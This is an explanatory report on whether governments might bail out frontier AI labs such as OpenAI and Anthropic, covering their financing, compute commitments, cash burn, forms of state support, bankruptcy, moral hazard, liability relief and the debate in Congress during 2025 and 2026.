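# Government bailouts of frontier AI labs, and how financial exposure affects their safety incentives

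## How frontier AI labs are financed and what counts as a bailout

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are independent, while Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger companies. Training and running these models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which the labs order years before they know what customers will pay. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had together promised to spend about $1.65 trillion on computing and related infrastructure, more than twelve times what they were earning in a year.

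A bailout of a frontier AI lab would mean public money or exceptional legal relief that spared the lab, its lenders or its owners a loss they would otherwise bear. The idea became a public controversy in the United States in November 2025. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the possibility of federal guarantees for the company's loans and then retracted it, and the White House flatly rejected the idea (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI, The 'Bailout,' and The Likely Path Forward*, 2025). Bailouts matter for safety as well as for taxpayers, because a company may take more risk if it expects to be rescued or is close to ruin.

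### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Customers supply part of the labs' funding. Individuals pay a monthly subscription, and businesses mostly pay by the token, a small unit of text or code that a model reads or writes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest.

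Labs also sell equity, or shares in the company. Shareholders have no right to repayment and lose first if the business fails. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The new shares brought in about $79.4 billion before fees, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion at the same price, as Observer reported in *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic expected to keep about $104.8 billion from the two sales after fees. Google and the chipmaker AMD had already pledged part of that money.

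Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and it had a $15 billion credit line from banks. It gets a larger sum indirectly, through companies set up to borrow money, buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. Those companies owe the debt, and Anthropic owes them rent. The chipmaker Broadcom partly guarantees one such arrangement, worth $63 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom's guarantee is a private backstop, but a government could offer a similar one.

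Broadcom is one of several suppliers that help finance their customers' purchases from them. Google, for example, had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic by the time of the filing and had committed $20 billion more, while Anthropic had committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google. Critics call such deals circular because the same cash can go out as investment and come back as revenue.

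Frontier AI labs spend most of their money on compute, the industry's word for chips, data centres and the power to run them. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27% of this, or $2.4 billion, went on serving customers, and at least $5.9 billion went on training new models, research and the company's own use of Claude. Revenue was $16.3 billion. Anthropic's current products therefore earn several times what it costs to serve them, and the financial strain comes from developing the next models and paying for capacity for customers it doesn't yet have. OpenAI had less left after serving its customers. Its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the service, was 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds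 $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026).

A compute commitment is a contract to buy computing capacity over future years, and the lab owes the money regardless of its revenue. Many of these contracts are "take-or-pay". If Anthropic uses less of Google's capacity than it promised to, for example, it must pay Google the difference. When Anthropic's planned spending stood at $518 billion, about 80% of it was non-cancelable or due regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Other contracts are easier to leave. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) noted that Anthropic can end its deal with SpaceX from 2027 on 90 days' notice. A lab's total commitments therefore overstate what it would owe if it canceled early, though not by much for Anthropic.

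Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast early in 2026 that a company that buys computing capacity for tenfold yearly growth goes bankrupt if it gets fivefold growth.

### OpenAI and Anthropic side by side

Anthropic's financial figures come from its filings with the US securities regulator. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from investor documents and people who talked to reporters, so the two sets are not comparable item by item.

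Annualized revenue is recent sales scaled up to a year, not a forecast. Anthropic scales up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI adds a yearly projection of recent usage to its revenue from active subscriptions, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (2026). *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out that Anthropic also counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales. The revenue gap between the two is therefore somewhat smaller than it looks.

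Reports of OpenAI's loss for the third quarter of 2026 differ on whether to count shares given to staff as pay. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* puts the operating loss at $10.9 billion, an adjusted figure that excludes $2.6 billion of these shares, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*. ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026) includes them and gives $13.5 billion. This larger figure is closer to the full cost of the business, because paying staff in shares dilutes the existing owners, while the smaller one is closer to the cash that left the company.

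Anthropic's net loss can mislead for a different reason. Its operating loss for the same quarter was $567 million, but its net loss was $23.3 billion, as The Standard reported in *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Most of the difference comes from the convertible notes. As Anthropic's value rises, the notes become worth more to their holders, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss under accounting rules, even though no cash leaves the company.

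| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Annualized revenue | about $50 billion (end of November) | about $81 billion (end of October) |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion, or $13.5 billion with pay in shares | $0.6 billion |
| Cash flow | burn of $45 billion expected for 2026 | $6.6 billion inflow from operations, January to September |
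| Money in hand, end of September | more than $130 billion | about $132 billion, before the November share sale |
| Compute commitments | about $750 billion by the end of the decade | $901 billion up to 2045, of which $452 billion falls before the end of 2030 |

Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in. The $45 billion figure for OpenAI comes from CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), and Anthropic's inflow figure comes from ynet. Anthropic's inflow covers only operations, not spending on equipment, so it looks a little better than a figure comparable to OpenAI's would. Anthropic's $132 billion includes short-term investments as well as cash, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

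Anthropic has committed to spend more in total, but OpenAI's near-term commitments are larger relative to its revenue. They come to about fifteen times its annualized revenue through 2030, compared with five to six times for Anthropic. Anthropic's total excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion it plans to spend on Google's chips, because that deal has no fixed dollar amount. Even without that spending, Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The share sale gives it time to reach that level, since the proceeds and its September holdings come to roughly $237 billion, and $70.7 billion of its commitments are due in the twelve months after September.

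### How long OpenAI's cash would last

If OpenAI started with $130 billion at the end of September 2026 and used up $45 billion a year, its money would last 2.9 years, until about August 2029. The starting sum is uncertain because Tom's Hardware France's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) says only that the cash reserves are "more than" $100 billion. With exactly $100 billion, the money would last 2.2 years, until about the end of 2028.

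The division assumes a steady burn, but OpenAI's has not been steady. Early in 2025 the company expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. It later raised that forecast to $17 billion, then to $25 billion, and by December 2026 to $45 billion. Spending also rose sharply in the second half of the year, so the current monthly burn is probably above the yearly average.

OpenAI's own longer forecast points the same way. In September it expected to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030* (2026). Take away the $45 billion for 2026 and the $40 billion that OpenAI now expects for 2027, and $193 billion remains for the three years after that, or about $64 billion a year. On that path $130 billion would last until roughly the spring of 2029. (The two forecasts date from different months, so this is a rough check.)

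The sum also leaves out new funding. In late 2026, OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion from investors and had about $15 billion of it. It also planned to sell shares to the public in 2027 and was considering debt. Any of these would push the date back. Revenue could move it either way. The 2027 forecast is for revenue to triple to $105 billion, but the November figure was nearly 20% below the company's own outlook for the quarter, and sales had hardly grown in two months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, adds that such leaked figures often don't follow standard accounting practice.

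Companies usually fail before their cash runs out, because lenders and investors look ahead and tend to pull back while some money is left. Based on these figures, OpenAI is unlikely to run short in 2027 unless its cash burn rises steeply again. The danger is greater toward the end of the decade, if revenue stalls while the commitments fall due and investors have stopped buying shares.

### Labs inside a larger company

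Google DeepMind has no such deadline for raising money because it is funded by its parent, Google, which makes large profits from advertising and cloud services. If DeepMind's models failed in the market, Google's shareholders would see lower profits, and Google might shrink or close the lab. No separate group of lenders would ask Washington for help. A government would have to consider a bailout only if Google itself were in financial trouble, which a weak AI product alone would be unlikely to cause.

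A wealthy parent company can also pay more in damages if its lab causes harm. But it can cut the lab's budget at any time for its own reasons, and the lab has little say.

xAI falls somewhere between. It belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which raised about $75 billion in its own share sale in June 2026 and had a market value near $1.95 trillion in November, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). But SpaceX's AI unit also expects up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic for computing power, so a parent can depend on a rival of its own lab.

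### Forms of state support

Governments help companies in many ways, most of them routine. The table runs from the most ordinary to the most exceptional.

| Form | What the government does | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Buys a service that it wants, such as access to a model | Anything it pays above the market price |
| Tax credit | Cuts the tax bill of a company that builds, say, a data centre | The tax it gives up, whether or not the company survives |
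| Direct loan | Lends public money itself | The part that the borrower never repays |
| Loan guarantee | Promises a private lender to repay the loan if the borrower defaults | The guaranteed share of the shortfall, and nothing if the borrower pays |
| Equity stake | Buys shares in the company | The whole stake, though it gains if the shares rise |
| Emergency lending | Lends to a firm that private lenders have abandoned | The unpaid part, at the moment when default is most likely |

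The same form of government help can be routine or exceptional. A purchase contract is a rescue when an agency pays years in advance for a service it does not need from a supplier about to default. A government may also buy shares in a healthy company as ordinary industrial policy.

Guarantees are the hardest to classify because they cost the government nothing at first. Suppose a bank lends a lab $10 billion for a data centre and the government guarantees 80% of any loss. If the lab defaults and the chips and buildings sell for $4 billion, the shortfall is $6 billion, of which the government pays $4.8 billion and the bank $1.2 billion. If the lab never defaults, the government pays nothing, but the lab still benefits because the guarantee lowered its interest rate from the start. A reduction of two percentage points on $10 billion saves it $200 million a year.

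A subsidy comes before a company is in trouble and encourages it to do something, such as build in a particular place, while a bailout comes after trouble has started and spares somebody a loss. A backstop is a government's promise, made before any failure, to cover losses if a borrower cannot pay. It works as a subsidy when the government signs it and as a bailout if a lender later calls on it, by which point the government has no choice but to pay. This is why people who oppose bailouts often object to guarantees for solvent companies.

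### Bankruptcy, and whose losses a bailout covers

A company that cannot pay its debts can ask a court for protection under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code and keep operating, usually under the same managers. Filing immediately stops most lenders and suppliers from collecting debts or seizing equipment. The company can borrow new money that ranks ahead of older debts, and with the court's approval it can drop contracts and leases it no longer wants. The other party then has a claim for damages but often recovers only part of it. Creditors vote on a plan to divide the value of the business. Lenders with collateral come first, then other creditors, then shareholders, who often get nothing. If no plan works, the case can become a Chapter 7 liquidation, in which a trustee sells the assets. A lab in Chapter 11 could therefore drop even a "non-cancelable" compute contract with the court's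 approval, leaving the supplier to claim damages alongside other creditors. Its models could keep running throughout the case if someone still supplied chips and power.

Saving a company is therefore different from saving the people who put money into it. For example, a lab might owe $100 billion when its business is worth only $60 billion if kept running. In bankruptcy, the lenders could take over the business and lose $40 billion, the owners would lose everything, and users might notice very little. If the government covered the lenders' $40 billion loss, it would rescue the lenders but not the owners. If it instead put $60 billion into the company and left the old shares in place, the company would be worth $120 billion, the lenders would be safe, and the owners would keep part of the $20 billion left after the debt. The lab keeps operating in all three cases, but the cases differ in who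 bears the losses, and therefore in what the next lab's owners and lenders expect to happen if it fails.

### Moral hazard and the two kinds of rescue

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Amodei's remark about bankruptcy describes a restraint on risk-taking. A lab that orders too much compute can go bankrupt, so its managers have reason to order carefully. They have less reason to if they expect the government to step in. Similarly, a bank that might lose its money studies borrowers and charges reckless ones more, but it has little reason to do either if it expects the Treasury to pay.

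A firm has an implicit guarantee when people widely believe that the state will rescue it, even though the state has made no such promise. People usually believe this about firms that are "too big to fail", whose collapse would hurt so many others that the state is expected to prevent it. How strongly the guarantee affects incentives depends on the terms people expect. Managers who would lose their jobs and their shares in a rescue still have good reason to avoid needing one.

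One reason a lab could need rescue is commercial failure, in which its revenue falls short of what it has committed to pay. The losses fall mostly on lenders, suppliers, shareholders and staff, nearly all of whom chose to deal with the lab and could have asked for better terms. Expecting rescue from this kind of failure first affects how much a lab borrows and how much compute it orders.

In an accident, a model harms outsiders who never agreed to the risk, for instance by helping criminals shut down hospitals. Anthropic lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the risks in its prospectus, and Muppidi and Hirsch note that these could expose the company to product liability. The state might rescue a lab after an accident by compensating the victims, capping what the lab owes them, or keeping the lab open after the claims have made it insolvent. Expecting such help is directly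 relevant to a lab's safety work, including how long it tests a model, how well it guards the model against theft, and whether it delays a release.

Even if the government never bails out a lab, the lab may not pay for all the harm from an accident, because it cannot pay out more than it has. If a model did $500 billion of damage, a company with $130 billion in hand could cover about a quarter of it in cash, and the victims or the taxpayer would bear most of the rest. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. Financial trouble and accidents can also make each other more likely. A lab short of cash may cut its testing, and a lab that has had an accident may lose the customers whose payments were meant to cover its compute contracts.

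## What the labs asked for and what officials answered

OpenAI had asked for federal support in writing before Friar used the word "backstop". In 2025 it sent two letters to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, and both are public.

### OpenAI's two letters to the White House

Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the first letter on 13 March 2025 as advice for the administration's AI Action Plan. Most of its fifteen pages deal with state regulation, export controls, copyright and government use of AI, and only a few lines deal with money. Lehane wrote that data centres need a lot of capital, particularly when newcomers build them to compete with the big cloud companies. He endorsed several kinds of help, which he described as the administration's own ideas. The government could set up a sovereign wealth fund,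 which is a state-owned investment fund. It could offer "offtake and guarantees". Offtake is a promise to buy what a project will produce, which would give agencies computing power and assure investors of a customer. The government could also use tax credits, loans and other credit enhancement, meaning anything that makes a loan safer for the lender. Lehane did not specify any sums or recipients.

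The second letter, which Lehane (2025) sent on 27 October as chief global affairs officer, is more specific about who would get what.

| Letter | Form of support | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| March | Sovereign wealth fund, government purchases and guarantees, tax credits, loans | Builders of AI infrastructure, unnamed |
| October | A wider version of the existing chip-factory tax credit | Suppliers of chip factories, makers of grid equipment, makers of AI servers, and AI data centres |
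| October | Grants, cost-sharing, loans or loan guarantees | Manufacturers, for example of transformers, cables, metals and chip materials |
| October | Existing federal loan and grant programmes | Builders of power lines |
| October | A strategic reserve of raw materials | Domestic producers of copper, aluminium, rare earths and chip materials |

The tax credit is the request that would cover data centres. It was worth 35% of qualifying investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). If Congress extended it and all the spending qualified, the owner of a $10 billion data centre would save $3.5 billion in tax whether or not the centre made money. Lehane argued that extending the credit would lower the cost of capital and draw in private investors. The loan guarantees in the same letter are for manufacturers. He suggested that the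 government start with its existing powers under the Defense Production Act (a law for supporting industries that matter to national defence) and at the Energy Department's loan office.

The companies making these requests could still raise money privately, so they were asking for subsidies and backstops, not a bailout.

### Friar's remark and the denials

Friar went further than either letter. On 5 November 2025 she told a Wall Street Journal interviewer that the government could provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would make it possible to finance data-centre chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly", according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Altman (Warren, 2026). The guarantee would have supported borrowing for equipment that OpenAI itself depends on.

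Friar soon withdrew the remark. She said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to an earlier letter from Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). On 6 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centres and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote shortly after Friar's comments that there would be "no federal bailout of AI".

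Altman and Sacks ruled out different things. Altman's statement on guarantees covers OpenAI's own data centres, while his remark on bailouts is a general principle. Sacks covered the whole industry but spoke only of a bailout, and many people would not use that word for a tax credit or a guarantee for a healthy borrower.

On 18 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, what support they planned to give AI companies. She also asked whether any official had prepared an "explicit or implicit backstop", and when the government would use it. She wanted answers by 1 December. Her office reported in *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026) that the White House never replied.

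In her January 2026 letter to Altman, Warren asked whether OpenAI stood by the October letter, which officials it had talked to about guarantees, and how much a guarantee would cut its interest costs. She also asked whether the company would share with taxpayers any gains from public support. She called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools, but objected to using them in ways that leave the public with the risk while executives and investors keep the profit.

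Her letter also includes an estimate of how far short OpenAI might fall. The company had then committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years. If its revenue reached $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, the total would be $1.1 trillion, or $300 billion less than the commitments. The estimate overstates the gap by leaving out 2026 and 2027, for which OpenAI expected about $90 billion of revenue in total, but understates it by assuming that all revenue goes toward the commitments and none toward staff or other expenses.

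### Did Altman contradict the October letter?

Ten days before Altman said that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres, the company asked the White House for loan guarantees and for a tax credit covering AI data centres. OpenAI would benefit from both even if other companies received the money. Its partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, according to a Financial Times count that Warren cites, and they could charge OpenAI less rent if they paid less tax on the buildings. In her November letter, Warren described the guarantees as a way to prop up OpenAI's investments in data centres.

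Others have accepted both statements and found them compatible. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* concluded that OpenAI was still seeking federal support, "just not for itself directly". The guarantees in the October letter are for manufacturers. Data centres appear only under the tax credit, which, unlike a guarantee, does not commit the government to repay lenders if the borrower defaults.

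The second reading of the October letter is the better one, and Warren's November description goes beyond the text. But that reading leaves Altman's denial quite narrow. As Warren pointed out in January, Altman did not reject industry-wide loans and guarantees, and OpenAI would be among their main beneficiaries. The March letter is harder to reconcile with what Altman said, because Lehane endorsed "guarantees" straight after writing about the cost of data centres. Even so, the word appears next to offtake, so it may refer to guaranteed purchases instead of guaranteed loans. Altman did plainly contradict Friar's statement.

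### A public stake in the labs

In 2026 the discussion moved from guarantees to shares. By June, OpenAI and the Trump administration had been negotiating a government stake in the company for over a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Altman had reportedly first raised the idea in 2025. Under the proposal, OpenAI would give shares to a public fund that would pay citizens. President Trump said the public could "essentially become a partner". The two sides had not agreed on terms.

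By July the proposal was for OpenAI to give up 5% of its shares, worth nearly $43 billion at its $852 billion valuation, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Altman wanted every US developer, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, to contribute the same percentage of their shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil. None of the others had said whether they would join, and the fund would probably need an act of Congress. The government already held shares in the chipmaker Intel and other companies, but this time the company made the offer.

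Senator Bernie Sanders, who had discussed the idea with Altman, planned a much larger transfer. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies and give the government voting rights and board seats.

A gift of shares moves value from the company to the public, so it is not a bailout. But The Decoder reports critics' argument that a government with shares in a lab has a shareholder's reason to rescue it with public money. The Blaze's *OpenAI wants to make its losses public property* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, treats the stake as Friar's backstop under another name and predicts that politicians would justify every later favour as protecting the public's investment.

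A 5% stake gives the government little financial reason to rescue a lab. If the Treasury spent $60 billion to restore the value of OpenAI's shares, private owners would get 95% of any gain. The political reason could be stronger, because citizens who receive a yearly payment from the fund would notice when it shrank and complain to members of Congress. Sanders's plan would strengthen both motives, because the public would own far more of each company. It would also give public directors a say over how much risk the lab took, which a passive 5% stake would not.

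### National champions and the rescue of Nvidia's chief executive

In mid-November 2026 the Trump administration was preparing to name more than two dozen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as AI "national champions", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*, which relied on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The aim was to help American companies compete with Chinese companies for customers abroad. Companies on the list could get faster export licences, help with overseas operations and access to federal financing.

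In a related step on 16 November, the Commerce Department announced that it had selected 33 groups of companies to sell complete packages of American AI overseas. Selection brings government support but no contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that the support includes priority for export licences and federal financing, and treats the list of champions as a separate plan that the administration had yet to announce.

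Federal financing for a foreign sale does not cover a lab's losses at home. The label matters more for what lenders may infer from it. A bank might lend at a lower rate to a company that the government has publicly called a champion, assuming officials would be embarrassed to see it fail. That would be an implicit guarantee, but a weak one when the government gives the same title to more than two dozen companies, including competitors.

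A stronger signal came a week later and concerned a supplier rather than a lab. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal that raised national-security questions. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump lobbied it directly (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Nvidia had lost about $1.5 trillion in market value and regained nearly $1 trillion on the day he returned, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). Former labor secretary Robert Reich said that Nvidia and Huang had "officially been deemed too big to fail".

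No public money changed hands, and Nvidia was very profitable throughout, so this was not a bailout in the ordinary sense. Common Dreams also reports that Trump heavily implied that Huang would be safe from prosecution over possible export violations. Such legal relief would be closer to a bailout, although it would protect a manager rather than a lender. The episode is still better evidence than any speech of how Trump reacts when a fall in AI shares threatens the whole stock market. He intervened in person within days, without waiting for Congress. It is weaker evidence of how he would respond to a failing lab, because pressuring a board costs the Treasury nothing, while covering a lab's debts could cost it tens of billions of dollars.

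### Relief from liability

Nearly all of these exchanges concern commercial failure. The exception is a passage in the March 2025 letter that attracted much less attention than the word "guarantees". Lehane proposed that AI companies voluntarily share information about risks with the federal government and help it test models. In return, participating companies would get "liability protections", including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such rules was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models.

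Such protection would weaken a lab's financial reason to prevent accidents, though the federal testing that came with it might catch dangers the lab would have missed. Lehane did not say how much protection the companies would get, so it is impossible to tell from the letter which effect would be larger.

The issue came back on November 12, 2026, when the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, which it presented as an overdue update of old rules. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that the real effect would be to shield AI developers from claims after their models break into other companies' systems. They call this a "covert" bailout, a term from the law professor Cheryl Block. An overt bailout gives a company cash or credit, while a covert one helps it through looser rules, lower taxes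 or protection from competitors.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer apply the term "bailout" broadly. Their main target is a bill that would enact many of the energy policies the AI industry favours. The Senate had passed it, but the House had not yet voted. A law that speeds up power line construction helps a thriving lab as much as a failing one, and is better described as a subsidy. Their point about liability is stronger. If agencies cap what a developer owes for damage its model causes, the victims bear a loss that the developer would otherwise have borne, without Congress having to vote for a rescue.

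### Resolutions in Congress

In late October 2026 two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies. Eleven other members joined them, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). Casar's draft text would have the House oppose any measure to rescue insolvent AI companies or to shield their executives from the consequences of reckless conduct. The House would also oppose special help from the Federal Reserve, the Treasury or the federal deposit insurer, whether through emergency loans, debt guarantees or share purchases. It would oppose such help for banks and other financial firms with exposure to AI as well as for AI companies. The draft calls for insolvent AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy and for public help to go to workers,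 retirees and others whom a crash would hurt.

The measure is nonbinding and would only record the position of Congress (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). Its clauses on rescue refer to companies that are already insolvent, so they would not cover a guarantee for a solvent lab's data centre, of the kind Friar described. The preamble is about a market crash and does not mention accidents. Read literally, the clause against rescuing insolvent companies would cover a lab bankrupted by damages claims, but not a cap on those claims introduced before the lab became insolvent.

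Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, planned to introduce a resolution against AI bailouts when Congress returned after 23 November, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor. He would be the first senator to introduce one. A source familiar with the plan told Semafor that the resolution would oppose using public money to rescue companies and rich investors whose "speculative bets" on AI went wrong. Schiff was already urging Congress to refuse such bailouts, according to Charles (2026), in *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message*. News reports up to early December describe the resolution only as a plan.

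The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any resolution it has not adopted lapses then. The sponsors can try again in the next Congress with better odds. After the November elections, Democrats hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues.

Those majorities could pass both resolutions, but a binding ban would be much harder to enact. Trump could veto it, and if every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The change of control also makes a rescue that needs new money from Congress less likely, because the House could refuse to approve it. It does little to stop a rescue that the administration or the Federal Reserve could carry out under existing powers.

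### What the administration has said most recently

Sacks's sentence of November 2025 still appears to be the administration's plainest statement on the subject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since talked about the risk of a crash. In October 2026 he dismissed the possibility of "systemic" danger from the AI boom (Ruberry, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, 2026). When an interviewer asked him on 22 November whether Nvidia's financing of its own customers could cause wider damage if something went wrong, he answered that Nvidia was extremely profitable and that demand for its chips was nearly unlimited (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He attributed that month's fall in share prices partly to Democratic election gains and to fears that the Federal Reserve would tighten too far.

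By denying that a crash would be systemic, Bessent rejected the usual reason for a bailout, but he did not commit himself to anything if a crash does turn out to be systemic. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the president regards the industry as an engine of the stock market and has resisted anything that might slow it. That attitude would make it harder for him to let a large lab collapse, whatever his advisers said a year earlier.

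### How much such statements are worth as evidence

It is easy to reject the idea of a bailout when no lab is failing. In November 2025 Altman was facing a public outcry, and Sacks had no troubled company in front of him. Both would probably have said the same thing whether or not they expected a rescue one day, so their statements are very weak evidence of how likely one is. Whether a government could keep such a promise in a crisis is a separate question. The resolutions are slightly stronger evidence, because a member who has signed one would have to explain a later vote for a rescue. Thirteen House members have now signed.

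Requests for public support are more informative than denials, because asking brings a company bad publicity, as it did for OpenAI. The letters and Friar's remark are good evidence that OpenAI would have welcomed government credit for the industry, and that at least one senior executive wanted it for chips. They are not evidence that the company was counting on a bailout, and may be slight evidence that it wasn't. If lenders had already been sure that the government would cover OpenAI's debts, they would have lent to it cheaply without a guarantee, and Friar would have had little reason to suggest one.

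## The arguments for and against rescuing a lab

Whether a government should rescue a failing lab is a separate question from whether it would. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* reports that Altman told a podcast host in November 2025, on the day Friar talked about a backstop, that he expected the government to end up as "the insurer of last resort" for AI. He did not contradict himself by rejecting bailouts the next day, because he was then saying what the government should do, having earlier predicted what it would do.

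### Damage to the wider economy

A rescue makes economic sense if a lab's collapse would hurt people who had no dealings with it, the damage would exceed the cost of the rescue, and no cheaper remedy exists.

Few people dispute the first condition. AI companies lend to one another, and The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026) warns that one failure could therefore leave the whole industry short of cash. Ramzanali argues in *After the AI Crash* (2026) that AI investment is propping up the US economy and that a correction could look like 2008, according to a summary by his employer, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Less than three weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that "we can't afford to go backwards", though he denied that he was arguing for a bailout.

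Opponents of bailouts usually reply that labs differ from banks. When a big bank fails, households and other banks lose access to money they need to pay their bills, but no AI company holds such money, as Matthew Scherer points out in the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. Labs also employ few people. General Motors had 242,000 employees in 2008, while OpenAI had roughly 4,000 when Scherer wrote in 2026. But Scherer does expect an AI crash to hurt electric utilities that borrowed to build for AI demand, and insurers and pension funds that lent money for data centres.

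The government could help those institutions directly, probably for less than it would cost to rescue the lab. Suppose a lab owes $100 billion in rent on data centres, and insurers and pension funds hold $20 billion of the debt behind the buildings. Paying the lab's rent would cost up to $100 billion, and most of it would go to investors and suppliers who knew the risk. Covering the insurers' and pension funds' losses on the debt would cost at most $20 billion.

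Officials can help creditors directly only if they know who holds the debt, and much of it is held by private funds that disclose little. In a panic, officials might rescue the lab instead, simply because they could do it over a weekend. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI has become nearly synonymous with the AI industry, so its failure could also destroy confidence in healthy labs. The economic argument for a rescue is therefore weak for an isolated failure and gets stronger the less officials know about who would lose money.

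### National security

Friar called AI "almost a national strategic asset" and mentioned competition with China, in remarks quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus. The full argument is that advanced AI matters to defence, the United States can rely only on American labs for it, China will support its own companies, and Washington therefore cannot let a leading American lab fail.

The Open Markets Institute rejects the first premise, arguing that generative AI makes too many errors for military use and breaks down on moderately complex tasks. That objection is out of date. OpenAI noted in a letter about computing power for the government that one of its models disproved a central conjecture in geometry in May 2026. Scherer himself reports that the US military already uses Claude, inside a Palantir system that ranks targets, and he suspects that the system contributed to a deadly strike on a school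 in Tehran. If he is right, the strike is a reason to restrict the system's use, but it also shows that the technology already matters in war.

Leicht objects more persuasively that a lab needing a bailout has probably missed its revenue targets, and that sceptics will ask why such an important technology could not pay for itself. That question would hurt the lab politically, but its financial failure would be weak evidence that the technology is unimportant. A lab can go bankrupt simply by ordering too much computing capacity, and its models would be just as useful to the armed forces as before.

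Washington can match Chinese subsidies without rescuing any one company's investors, by funding chips, power and research for every American lab. Customers of a failed American lab might switch to a cheap Chinese model, but they could also switch to another American one.

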